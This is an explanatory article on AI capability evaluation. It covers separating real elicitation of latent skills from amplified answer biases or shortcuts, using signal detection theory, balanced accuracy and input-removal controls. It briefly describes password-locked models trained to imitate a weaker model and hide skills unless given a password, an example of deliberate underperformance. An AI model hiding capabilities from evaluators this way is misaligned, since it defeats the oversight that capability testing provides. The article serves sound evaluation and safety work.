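# Capability Elicitation or Amplified Default Priors: Telling Them Apart in AI Evaluations

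## What is elicitation, and what else can raise a score?

Capability elicitation is the practice of changing a language model's prompt, tools, activations or weights to bring out an ability the model already has. A language model is a neural network that produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Developers and governments test these models for skills that could do harm, such as breaking into computer systems. A model often scores much better after some work on the prompt or some extra training. This work may have uncovered a skill the model already had, which is how evaluators tend to interpret the improvement. But extra training can also teach the model a new skill, and a score can rise without any change in skill if the model's existing tendency towards certain answers grows stronger and those answers happen to be correct on the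 test.

A latent capability is a skill that a model can carry out but does not show under ordinary prompting. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists ways to elicit one: prompts that ask for a strategy or split the task into steps, tools such as a Python interpreter or internet access, picking the best of several answers, and scaffolds, which are programs that run the model in a loop and let it revise its work. AISI compares the possible gains to those from five to twenty times more training compute. The guide describes the aim as to "unlock or enhance" latent abilities. Unlocking leaves a skill as it was, but enhancing adds to it and at some point becomes teaching, which means giving a model a new skill through training.

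### How a test produces a score

A capability test is a list of questions or tasks plus a rule for marking the answers. MMLU, a widely used test, has four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. A script compares the letter the model gives with the answer key and reports the percentage correct. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that this score is an inference rather than a measurement. The inference rests on a theory that psychologists devised in the early twentieth century for testing people, in which an observed score is true ability plus random error, φ = θ + ε, and the errors average out to zero.

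The wording of a question, the sampling settings and the surrounding context can each push a language model's score in a consistent direction, so Jo and Wilson give each its own term: φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + εᵢ, where θᵢ is the ability on question i, xᵢ its wording, h the settings and c the context. A new system prompt changes c, and the score can rise while θ stays the same. Successful elicitation also leaves θ unchanged, since the skill was already there. Another theory in the same paper helps to distinguish elicitation from bias. It gives each question a slip probability (a wrong answer despite having the skill) and a guess probability (a right answer without it). Elicitation lowers the slip probability, while a bias that matches the answer key raises the guess probability. Most tests report only the average score, which rises in both cases.

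An intervention is whatever the evaluator changes to raise the score. Apart from giving the model tools, there are three main kinds. Prompting changes the model's input text. Fine-tuning trains the model further, on worked examples or by reward, which changes its weights. Steering adds a fixed vector, the steering vector, to the model's activations, the internal numbers that each layer passes to the next, without changing the text or weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) made a steering vector v by subtracting a model's activations on neutral text from its activations on text about a concept. They then added v to the activations h at a chosen strength α, so that h′ = h + αv. Because the vector is the same whichever question follows, there is an obvious reason to suspect that a gain from steering comes from a general lean towards one answer,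 although later layers can still combine the vector with the question.

### Four explanations of a gain

If an intervention raises a model's score from 46% to 68%, it may have unlocked a latent capability. Such hidden capabilities can exist, because researchers have built them on purpose. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes models trained to show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, so their low scores without the password don't reflect what they can do.

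An intervention can also raise a score by teaching the model the skill. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a latent skill and a model without the skill can start from the same score, and that training can raise accuracy in both cases. The paper also distinguishes a smaller gain that often comes first, when the model only learns the expected answer format. Even a real gain in skill can be narrow. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on questions about whether to use a given tool in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. Accuracy on held-out questions rose by 17 to 24 points, and the models got better at telling warranted actions from unwarranted ones. But on other benchmarks about when to act, the training helped no more than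 training on shuffled labels.

A third possibility is prior amplification, in which a score rises because an intervention strengthens a model's default prior, without adding or revealing any skill. The default prior is the distribution of answers or strategies a model falls back on before it takes the particular input into account. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts that had hundreds of acceptable answers. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, "hammer" 95% of the time when asked for a tool, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when told "Pick a word". On the open models whose training stages Parikh could compare, supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) was the largest single step towards these shared favourites. If "oak" is the correct answer to many questions on a quiz, any intervention that makes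 a model more likely to say "oak" will raise its score.

The last explanation is a shortcut that uses only part of the input. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave a small model the ten answer options from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and withheld the questions. Random guessing would score 10%, but the model scored 23% with prompting alone and 41% after fine-tuning on options without questions. The 18-point gain reflects a better ability to tell a correct option from the wrong ones beside it. This shortcut differs from a default prior because the answers depend on part of the input, though not on the knowledge or reasoning the test is meant to measure.

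The explanations make different predictions about what happens next:

| Explanation | New questions from the same test | Questions from elsewhere, with a different answer mix | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The intervention unlocked a latent capability | Gain holds | Gain mostly holds | Anyone who finds a working prompt or method gets the skill |
| The intervention taught a skill | Gain holds | Gain holds as far as the training reached | The skill goes to people who have the trained weights or can repeat the training |
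| The intervention amplified a default prior | Gain holds while the answer mix stays the same | Gain shrinks, vanishes or becomes a loss | More of one answer, right or wrong |
| The model got better at a shortcut | Gain holds | Gain vanishes with the cue | Little help, since real problems rarely carry the test's cues |

The first column is a problem because setting questions aside for a final check, the standard guard against a model that has memorised its training data, doesn't rule out the last two rows. The held-back questions have the same answer mix and cues as the training questions. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. Although the model could not read scans, on the held-out test it beat every frontier model in their comparison and outscored radiologists by more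 than 10% on average. An input-removal control, which repeats a test with the relevant input deleted, directly checks for such gains.

The second column reflects a general difference between skills and tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) models a capability as something it never hurts to have more of, and a propensity (a systematic tendency) as something with an ideal band, outside which success falls off on either side. In one of its examples, a system that likes red must choose the pot with more money. If red holds $100 and blue $101, even a slight liking for red leads to the wrong choice. If blue holds $200, the system can like red quite a lot and still choose correctly. Likewise, whether strengthening a default prior helps depends on the items, so a gain that turns into a loss when the items change was probably not a gain in skill.

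### Priors over answers and priors over strategies

The simplest priors are response biases, which are tendencies to give certain answers regardless of the input. When Lederman and Mahowald asked one large model to name a concept they had injected into its activations, 74.8% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Other biases favour "yes", "no", or option A. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five models questions about legal texts and found that in English they leaned towards "no", and mostly still did when he reworded the questions so that "no" meant agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". In personality questionnaires, response bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% of the variation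 between people, according to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026).

On multiple-choice tests, models can also favor certain answer letters. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran MMLU four times, with the correct answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. For the small Qwen3-1.7B, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points with a plain prompt. Adding five worked examples, a very common elicitation method, widened the gap to 56.9 points, while asking the model to think step by step reduced it to 5.1. On the English test, the gaps for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 were between 1.5 and 8.1 points, and models that reason at length before answering were almost unaffected. This bias is therefore mostly a problem with small models and short answers, though GPT-5.2 still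 showed a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese.

A prior can also concern how a model approaches a problem, such as whether it writes code, reasons in prose, or answers at once. This kind is harder to judge, because a model that writes programs more often may well produce answers that depend on every number in the question, while answering "yes" more often involves no closer analysis of the question. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of training by automatic reward, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a mathematics test after training with random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are correct, compared with 29.1 points after training with correct rewards. One explanation, which has serious rivals, is that the training amplified the model's existing tendency to reason in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) offers a more general account, in which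 random rewards can make useful behaviour more available if the starting model can already produce it.

Writing more code is not always better, either. In the logic puzzles of *Mirage or Method?* (2025), training with correct rewards made Qwen2.5-7B write less code, and Llama models hardly wrote any before or after training. A strategy prior can therefore raise scores on one test and lower them on another, as an answer prior can. But "only a prior" is a much weaker objection to a gain when the prior is over strategies, since choosing a better method may be exactly how a model comes to use a latent skill.

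### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions, and the correct answer is "yes" for 70 and "no" for 30. A model ignores the questions and answers "yes" at random 40% of the time. On average, it gets 28 of the yes-questions and 18 of the no-questions right, for an accuracy of 46%. An evaluator then finds a prompt that raises the yes-rate to 95%. The model still ignores the questions, but it now gets an average of 66.5 yes-questions and 1.5 no-questions right, which raises its accuracy to 68%.

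A model that ignores the input has an expected accuracy of py + (1 − p)(1 − y), where p is the share of "yes" in the answer key and y is the model's yes-rate. Each extra point of yes-rate changes accuracy by 2p − 1 points, which is 0.4 here, so a 55-point increase in yes-rate raises the score by 22 points. If 30% of the answers in the key had been "yes", the same prompt would have cut accuracy from 54% to 32%.

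Balanced accuracy removes this effect. It is the average of the model's accuracy on yes-questions and its accuracy on no-questions. These are 40% and 60% before the new prompt, and 95% and 5% after it, so the average is 50% both times. A model that ignores the input must score 50%, because whatever it gains on one kind of question it loses on the other. A model that used the input and got 68% of each kind right would have the same overall accuracy of 68%, but its balanced accuracy would be 68% instead of 50%.

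*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing automated judges, which are models that grade other models' output. In one of its cases, 8.3% of the items were rule violations. Judge B had higher plain accuracy than judge A (90% against 85%) because it leaned towards the more common answer, "no violation". But B caught only 57% of the violations, while A caught 76%, and A had the higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%).

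A shift in bias doesn't change balanced accuracy for a model with no skill, but most models have some, and for them it can. Dong and colleagues made four models readier to act without significantly changing how well they told the cases apart, and balanced accuracy still rose by up to six points on benchmarks where a model had started out too reluctant. They also found two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, though one hardly ever called a tool and the other called it on most examples. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, uses d′ to measure how well the answers discriminate and a separate measure, the criterion, for how much evidence a "yes" requires.

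### Why the mistake matters in both directions

Suppose the 100 questions each show a piece of software and ask whether it has a security vulnerability. The model answers "yes" to nearly everything, but someone who takes the rise from 46% to 68% at face value will report that it is learning to find vulnerabilities. That report could put the model over a capability threshold, the level at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards, and the developer would then spend money and delay a release because of the mistake.

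The same test can also lead an evaluator to mistake real skill for bias. Imagine a second model that answers "yes" to 20% of the programs with holes and to only 2% of those without. It can clearly distinguish the two groups to some extent, yet its accuracy is about 43%, far below the 68% of the model that ignores its input. If a prompt then makes it less hesitant to answer "yes" and its score jumps, an evaluator who distrusts yes-rates may dismiss the gain as bias. The bias did change, but the model had the skill before the prompt, and anyone who found the same prompt could make use of it.

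For dangerous skills, this second error, explaining away a real ability, is the worse one, at least when the test is meant to set an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as producing an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve. Counting a false gain makes that bound looser than necessary, but explaining away a real ability makes it too low. Such an ability may also be easy to bring out, since *Bits That Count* reports that a single training example is sometimes enough when a model already has the capability.

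## How can a gain in skill be separated from a shift in answering tendency?

Signal detection theory separates skill from answering tendency by counting "yes" answers separately for questions where "yes" is right and questions where it is wrong. The theory was first used to study perception, in tasks such as hearing a faint tone, and later spread to medicine, law and factory inspection. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from radiology. In 1949 the president of the Radiological Society of North America noted that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. This was partly because some of them needed less evidence than others to report a problem.

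A yes/no test has signal trials, where the target is present, and noise trials, where it is absent. If the question is whether a program has a security vulnerability, the vulnerable programs are the signal trials and the safe ones are the noise trials. A "yes" on a signal trial is a hit, and a "yes" on a noise trial is a false alarm. The hit rate H and the false alarm rate F (also called the false positive rate) fully describe performance on the test.

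The theory assumes that every trial gives the observer some amount of evidence. These amounts form two overlapping bell curves, one for trials with the target and one, with a lower average, for trials without it. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres. The observer leans towards "no" when c is positive and towards "yes" when it is negative.

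Both follow from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

### A worked example

Suppose a model flags 30% of vulnerable programs and 5% of safe ones, and a new prompt raises the first figure to 70%. Whether the model has become better at spotting vulnerabilities depends on what share of the safe programs it now flags.

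| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new prompt | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 | 62.5% |
| After, if false alarms rise | 70% | 27.5% | 1.12 | 0.04 | 71.3% |
| After, if false alarms stay the same | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 | 82.5% |

If false alarms rise to 27.5%, the model tells the programs apart as well as before and has only lowered its threshold. Balanced accuracy still improves by nearly nine points, because the old threshold was far too strict. If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ almost doubles. Most real results fall between these two cases. With false alarms at 15%, d′ would be 1.56 and c would be 0.26, so both would have changed.

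In the last row of the table, the criterion c fell from 1.08 to 0.56, although the model is no more likely than before to flag a safe program. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which moves when the curves move apart. A lower c is therefore not enough to show that a model has become more inclined to flag programs whether or not they are safe, and an evaluator should report the false alarm rate next to it.

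The same formulas distinguish the two cases from the previous section. The model that ignored its questions had a d′ of 0 both before and after the new prompt, while its c fell from 0.25 to −1.64. The cautious model had lower accuracy, but its d′ was about 1.21.

A rise in d′ rules out a pure change of bias, but it can still come from an unlocked skill, a newly taught one or a shortcut.

### The ROC curve

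Each threshold gives one pair of hit and false alarm rates. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen signal trial carries more evidence than a randomly chosen noise trial. The AUC is 0.5 for an observer that can't tell the two apart and 1 for a perfect one. Under the bell-curve assumptions, AUC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z. The d′ values of 1.12 and 2.17 above therefore correspond to areas of 0.79 and 0.94.

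Researchers usually trace the curve for people by asking for confidence ratings. For an open model, they can instead use the log of the ratio between the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the evidence. Laubrock (2026) did this in *Represented but misread*, where he asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. In 23 of 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The answers alone therefore contained almost no information about sensitivity, but the probabilities behind them still ranked the texts.

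### What breaks the calculation

The formula for d′ fails when a model never gives a false alarm, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual fix is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of "yes" answers and 1 to the number of trials, for signal and noise trials alike. A model with no false alarms in 20 noise trials then has a false-alarm rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. The correction keeps d′ finite but makes it depend on the number of trials. With a hit rate of 30% and no false alarms, d′ is about 1.46 with 20 noise trials and 2.28 with 200. The psychology experiment *Joint attention supports working memory when gaze cues are reliable and task-relevant* used a similar correction, and the highest possible d′ was 3.18 in one condition and 1.93 in another because the number of trials differed.

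Hit rates near 100% cause a related problem. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), the hit rate stayed at the same ceiling throughout one experiment. Both d′ and c therefore varied only with the false alarm rate, so a model that rarely answered "yes" to noise appeared more sensitive whether or not it was.

Using too few noise trials can reverse the conclusion. In the worked example, which conclusion is right depends on whether the false alarm rate is 5% or 27.5%. A model whose true rate is 27.5% would still produce at most one false alarm in ten trials about 19% of the time. An evaluator with 500 vulnerable programs and ten safe ones could estimate the hit rate very precisely but d′ only poorly.

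The bell curves may also have different widths. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that a yes/no test cannot reveal this. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold even when the curves stay in place. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) checked the widths in three small models that answered trivia questions. He treated the questions a model got right as signal trials and those it got wrong as noise trials, and measured the evidence as the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its own answer. The evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones in all 42 conditions. The ratio of the noise width to the signal width, estimated from the slope of the ROC curve in z units, was mostly between 0.52 and 0.84.

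A ratio of 0.6 would change the worked example a great deal. Lowering the threshold until hits rose from 30% to 70% would push false alarms to 54%, and the standard formula would report a fall in d′ from 1.12 to 0.42 although the evidence was the same. False alarms of 27.5%, which looked like a pure change of criterion, would mean a real gain. The measure d_a allows for this:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

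where s is the noise width divided by the signal width. Cacioli's paper prints s on the hit term, which fits the inverse ratio. With s at 0.6, d_a would rise from 0.56 to 1.07 in the case that the simple formula calls a pure change of criterion. His widths come from models' confidence in their own answers and may not carry over to a test that asks for vulnerabilities, but they are a good reason to check the AUC before trusting a small change in d′.

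Even a clean shift in c has two possible causes: the threshold may have moved, or the evidence may have grown by the same amount on every trial. Both produce identical answers. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation*, a study of human vision, notes that only a direct measure of the internal state can tell them apart. This matters for steering because a vector that adds a little "danger" to the activations on every input would look just like a lower threshold for reporting danger. Neither change, though, is a gain in skill.

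### Multiple choice and open answers

For a multiple-choice test, an evaluator can repeat the yes/no calculation for each option. For option A, the hit rate is how often the model picks A when A is correct, and the false alarm rate is how often it picks A when another option is correct. Suppose that after an intervention the hit rate rises from 50% to 75% and the false alarm rate from 30% to 55%. The model now gets far more of the questions whose answer is A right, but d′ for A has barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.55.

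The results for the options are not independent, because a model that picks A more often must pick something else less often. *Does sadness impair color perception?*, a critique of an experiment in which people chose among four colours, recommends a multivariate version of the theory for such tasks. It also notes that the experiment's two trials per stimulus were far too few to separate poorer perception from a reluctance to press certain buttons. An integral can also convert the percentage correct into a single overall d′, but the standard conversion assumes a chooser with no favourite option. The conversion is also very steep near 100% correct. In Cacioli's four-choice test, 94.5% correct became a d′ of 2.85 and 97.5% became 3.31.

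Open answers have no fixed list of options, so a more general measure is useful. Mutual information is the number of bits that a model's answer reveals about the correct answer:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

Here X is the correct answer, Y is the model's answer and the sum runs over all pairs. The mutual information is zero if the model gives the same mix of answers whatever the correct answer is. A model that ignores its input could go from answering "apple" 20% of the time to 80%, and the mutual information would stay at zero.

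But when a model has some skill, mutual information can rise without any gain in d′, so it can't replace d′. With equal numbers of vulnerable and safe programs, the model in the worked example starts at 0.085 bits. It rises to 0.37 bits if d′ improves, but also to 0.135 bits if only the criterion moves, because answers based on a better-placed threshold preserve more of the model's evidence. Evaluators should also report accuracy, because a model that always gives the wrong answer gets the maximum mutual information too.

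The choice of X matters as well. If X is the question itself and the model always answers a given question the same way, the mutual information equals the entropy of its answers, even if it chooses them by counting the words in the question. Small samples inflate the estimate. On a four-option test with 100 questions, a model that ignores its input will show about 0.065 bits on average. Shuffling the model's answers among the questions and repeating the calculation gives a baseline to subtract. Grouping open answers into a few categories first also helps.

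### Do changes of bias leave sensitivity alone?

The method assumes that the criterion can be moved without moving d′. In people, it often can. *Boosts in brain signal variability track liberal shifts in decision bias* reports that average c went from −0.13 when participants were told to catch every target to 0.73 when they were told to avoid false alarms, while d′ stayed similar.

Laubrock tested the idea on language models by telling them what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% should make any model more likely to answer "AI" without helping it judge a text. Over 72 comparisons, c moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16. The changes in d′ had no consistent direction, but the confidence interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, so they weren't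 all noise. In the 14 comparisons where the answers varied enough for c to move freely, c moved reliably every time and d′ moved reliably in three.

The assumption therefore holds approximately, and a small change in d′ is weak evidence of a change in skill. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a model that rates damaged buildings. It counts a change as a pure criterion shift if d′ moves by no more than 0.10 and c moves by more than 0.10. On Laubrock's texts, just reordering the options would often have produced a change that fails this test.

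System prompts are a more realistic case. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models 72 system prompts, covering eight types of instruction at three levels of detail, with three wordings of each. Unsafe requests were the signal trials, and a refusal counted as "yes". Prompt type explained 28.6% of the variation in c not explained by other factors, compared with 8.0% for d′. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that put refusal first than under those that put answering first. More detailed instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ rose from 2.36 to 2.41, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

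The contrast is less sharp in raw units. The largest gap in c between types of prompt was 0.25, and d′ differed by 0.21 between prompts that stressed answering and prompts that stressed evidence. This is partly because c is half the sum of the same two z-values whose difference is d′, so its standard error is about half that of d′ and an equal shift is easier to detect in c. The consistency across models better supports Gupta and Tanwisuth's conclusion, since the effect on c had the same direction in every model, while the direction of the effects on d′ varied.

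Their d′ is also based on refusals, so a model that recognises an unsafe request but offers a harmless alternative counts as having missed it. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, labelled the responses, and a panel of models handled disputed cases. One human checker agreed with the labels on 69% of 105 responses. The three frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so their d′ values are too uncertain to rank them. The main result holds without these three models. Among the other ten, the type of prompt accounted for 36.0% of the leftover variation in c and 6.3% of that in d′.

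*Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similar pattern with warnings about misinformation. On Llama-3.1-8B, three kinds of added messages, one of them unrelated to the topic, shifted c by about 0.3 and changed the AUC by less than 0.005. Some prompts did change discrimination. On Gemma-2-27B, a set of generated examples lowered the AUC by 0.072 and a bare warning raised it by 0.061, so a prompt's effect on discrimination has to be measured.

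The assumption fails for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Cacioli preregistered the prediction that temperature would move only the criterion, c. He ran 8,000 questions through each of three models at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials. From the lowest temperature to the highest, c did move, but the AUC also rose by 0.071 to 0.146, more than the 0.016 his test allowed as "no change".

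Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one set of questions fell from 59.2% to 33.6% over the same temperature range, so the rise in AUC was not a gain in knowledge. Temperature changes which answers the model gives, so the trials differ at each setting, and the probabilities of right and wrong answers spread further apart. Cacioli's AUC measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, which can improve while the answers get worse. An evaluator who reports a rise in AUC needs to say what signal it was computed from. Cacioli also tried to move the criterion, c, with cautious and bold system prompts, but it hardly moved, and the cautious prompt reduced sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. However, his models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the 13 models in the refusal study responded to instructions much more predictably.

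### Measuring when a model acts

Ordinary c values cannot be compared across benchmarks, because the zero point of c depends on the mix of examples. If one test has harder noise trials than another, the midpoint between the curves differs. Dong and colleagues built a diagnostic, FlipAct, that avoids this problem by using a rule to calculate the evidence for each question.

FlipAct contains the tool questions from the previous section. Each situation has a number v, with the goal at 0, and the tool changes v by δμ, where δ is the direction and μ the size of the effect. The evidence, ΔU = |v| − |v + δμ|, is how much closer the tool brings v to the goal. For example, a very dry room is at −2. A humidifier adds 2, bringing the room to 0 for a score of +2. An industrial dehumidifier subtracts 3, bringing it to −5 for a score of −3. In a dangerously wet room the right answers flip, so a model that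 only knows what each tool does will fail.

The researchers then fitted a curve to how often a model answers "yes" at each score ΔU, P(yes) = σ(a(ΔU − τ)), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The slope a corresponds to d′, and τ, the score at which the curve crosses 50%, corresponds to the criterion. Over 44 open models, a mostly rose with size within a family, while τ had no such relation across families. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had τ values of +2.18 and −1.10. Of the 21 models with a well-determined τ, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted.

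Some of that reluctance was only a preference for answering "no". The models were also asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. Real caution keeps τ positive under both wordings, while a preference for "no" raises τ under the first and lowers it under the second. In four of the 16 models tested, this preference accounted for nearly all of the apparent caution. The other 12 remained cautious after accounting for it. Reversing the question is a simple control that any yes/no evaluation could include.

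FlipAct also shows that researchers can move the criterion on purpose. A steering vector raised the share of cases in which Mistral-24B called a tool from 37% to 55% on a separate benchmark, and c fell from 0.39 to −0.13. The researchers chose among steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, so this result is not independent evidence that steering preserves sensitivity. A better test is the experiment from the previous section that made four models readier to act by training them to imitate their own steered copies. On Qwen3-8B, τ went from +2.33 to −2.11 on held-out questions, and on five outside benchmarks the AUC of all four models stayed within 0.02 of its original value. Training on the correct answers, by contrast, raised a by 0.5 to 1.2 and also moved τ close to zero, so a large shift in bias does not rule out a real gain on the same test.

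The fitted curve describes the models' behavior only roughly. Models responded to whether a tool helped or harmed, but hardly at all to how much. They also accepted tools that slightly overshot the goal and left things no better about as often as they accepted helpful ones. In nine of the 21 models, the yes-rate never reached 50%, so τ comes from extending the curve beyond the data. The sign and rank of τ are more trustworthy than its exact value.

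### When training changes how a model uses evidence

The evidence is mixed on whether post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, mostly changes the criterion. In Cacioli's comparison of one base model with its assistant version, sensitivity differed by 0.055 and the criterion (c) by 0.48. But when Laubrock compared six base models with their post-trained versions, post-training lowered the sensitivity (d′) of their judgments about human and AI authorship by 0.34 on average, with a confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56.

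Many d′ values were below zero. For example, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper texts after post-training. A bias towards "human" or "AI" cannot produce a negative d′, because it shifts the answers on all texts equally. The model's preference for "AI" was stronger on texts by people than on texts by AI.

The model's activations already contained the information needed for the right answer. Laubrock trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, and they separated the two kinds of text with a median d′ of 1.35 on short chat messages and 2.66 on newspaper texts. Classifiers that only counted words did equally well or better, which makes this result less impressive. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but it doesn't by itself show that the model has a skill ready for use.

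A second task gives stronger evidence of a latent capability. Laubrock asked the models to judge negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could recover the truth of every statement from all six base models. Yet the answers of one base model, Apertus, had a d′ of −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 4.54, the highest value the test allowed, while the probe results stayed the same. Most of the gain therefore came from using information that the model already computed, and there was no sign that it had learned new facts.

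Laubrock then tried to produce such a change by fine-tuning a base model, OLMo 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 news texts correctly labeled as human- or AI-written. On held-out news, d′ reached 4.28, compared with 0.13 for a model trained with random labels. It also rose to 2.18 on newspaper texts from a different generator and to 1.39 on textbook summaries. On short chat messages it fell to −0.58, below the random-label model's −0.21, because the features that mark AI-written news do not mark AI-written chat messages in the same way.

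## What happens to the gain when the input is removed?

A gain that comes from a skill should mostly disappear when the input that the skill works on is removed. If an intervention only strengthened a default prior, or taught the model to use a cue elsewhere in the test, most of the gain should remain. The input-removal control measures how much of the gain remains. It can also catch shortcuts, which d′ cannot distinguish from skills.

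### The four-cell test

The evaluator first decides which part of the input the skill is supposed to use, such as the question, an image or a set of activations. They then run the same items in four conditions: with and without the intervention, and with and without that part of the input. The answer options, sampling settings and marking rule stay the same throughout. The input-dependent gain is

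G = (A₁₁ − A₀₁) − (A₁₀ − A₀₀)

where A is accuracy, the first subscript is 1 if the intervention is on, and the second is 1 if the input is present.

Suppose an evaluator tries a new prompt on a four-choice test, then repeats the test with the questions deleted, leaving only the answer options.

| | Old prompt | New prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and options | 45% | 60% | 15 points |
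| Options only | 30% | 43% | 13 points |
| Difference made by the question | 15 points | 17 points | 2 points |

The top row shows a 15-point gain, but the model gains 13 points even when it has no question to answer, so only 2 of the 15 points depend on the question.

If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a preference for one letter can't explain the 13 points. A model that just prefers one letter would score 25%, however strong the preference, so a score of 43% must come from the content of the options. If the correct answers are not evenly spread, the evaluator can also blank the options and measure how much the model scores from its letter preference alone.

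The input-dependent gain combines four noisy scores, so it is less certain than an ordinary gain. If the four scores are treated as independent, 500 questions give a standard error of about 4.3 points and a 95% interval from roughly −6.5 to 10.5. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take about 9,000 questions. Using the same questions in all four conditions usually reduces the standard error, because a question that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the others. The 500 questions are still enough to show the options-only gain is real, since 13 points is more than four times its standard error.

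*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports all four conditions for geometry problems with diagrams. The study used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model (one that takes images and text). With the diagrams, accuracy started at 17.5% and rose by 23.8 points. Without them, it started at 6.8% and rose by only 3.6 points. The input-dependent gain was therefore 20.2 points, so a stronger default prior can explain little of the improvement.

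The researchers also trained copies of the model without any diagrams. These copies gained 13.7 points on the ordinary test with diagrams, more than half of the full gain. Most of that gain also disappeared when the researchers removed the diagrams from the test, so the copies had become better at using diagrams even though their training included none. Learning the answer format doesn't explain this, because about half of the gain remained on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, training on blank grey images produced 78% of the full gain.

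The four cells show whether the answers depend on the input, but not where the model learned to use it. Training a copy of the model without the input helps show this. If the copy improves and its gain depends on having the image at test time, that is what we would expect from elicitation in a model that could already read diagrams, although the training may also have taught it some geometry.

### What to put in the input's place

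An evaluator can take the input away in several ways, and they don't all catch the same things.

| Replacement | What it catches | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | Gains from the rest of the prompt | The prompt may look broken, and the model may refuse |
| A blank, such as a grey image | The same gains, with the layout intact | A model can learn to recognise blanks |
| A content-free string, such as "N/A" | The default prior over answers under that exact prompt | It misses cues in any text that the string replaces |
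| Another input of the right kind, such as a different patient's X-ray | Answers based on what such inputs usually show | The new input may happen to support an answer |
| An unrelated question with the original options | Answers that the model picks whatever the question is | The model may object that no option fits |

Content-free strings were first used to correct a model's bias. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao et al., 2021) replaced the input with strings such as "N/A" and recorded the probability the model gave each answer. It then applied to real inputs the correction that would make all answers equally likely for the content-free string. Suppose a model that classifies reviews gives "positive" 70% and "negative" 30% for "N/A", and 60% and 40% for a real review. Dividing the second pair by the first and rescaling to a total of 100% gives 39% and 61%, so the answer changes to "negative".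 If an intervention multiplies the odds of "positive" by the same factor for every input, including "N/A", this correction cancels the effect exactly. Any gain that remains must come from an effect that differs between inputs.

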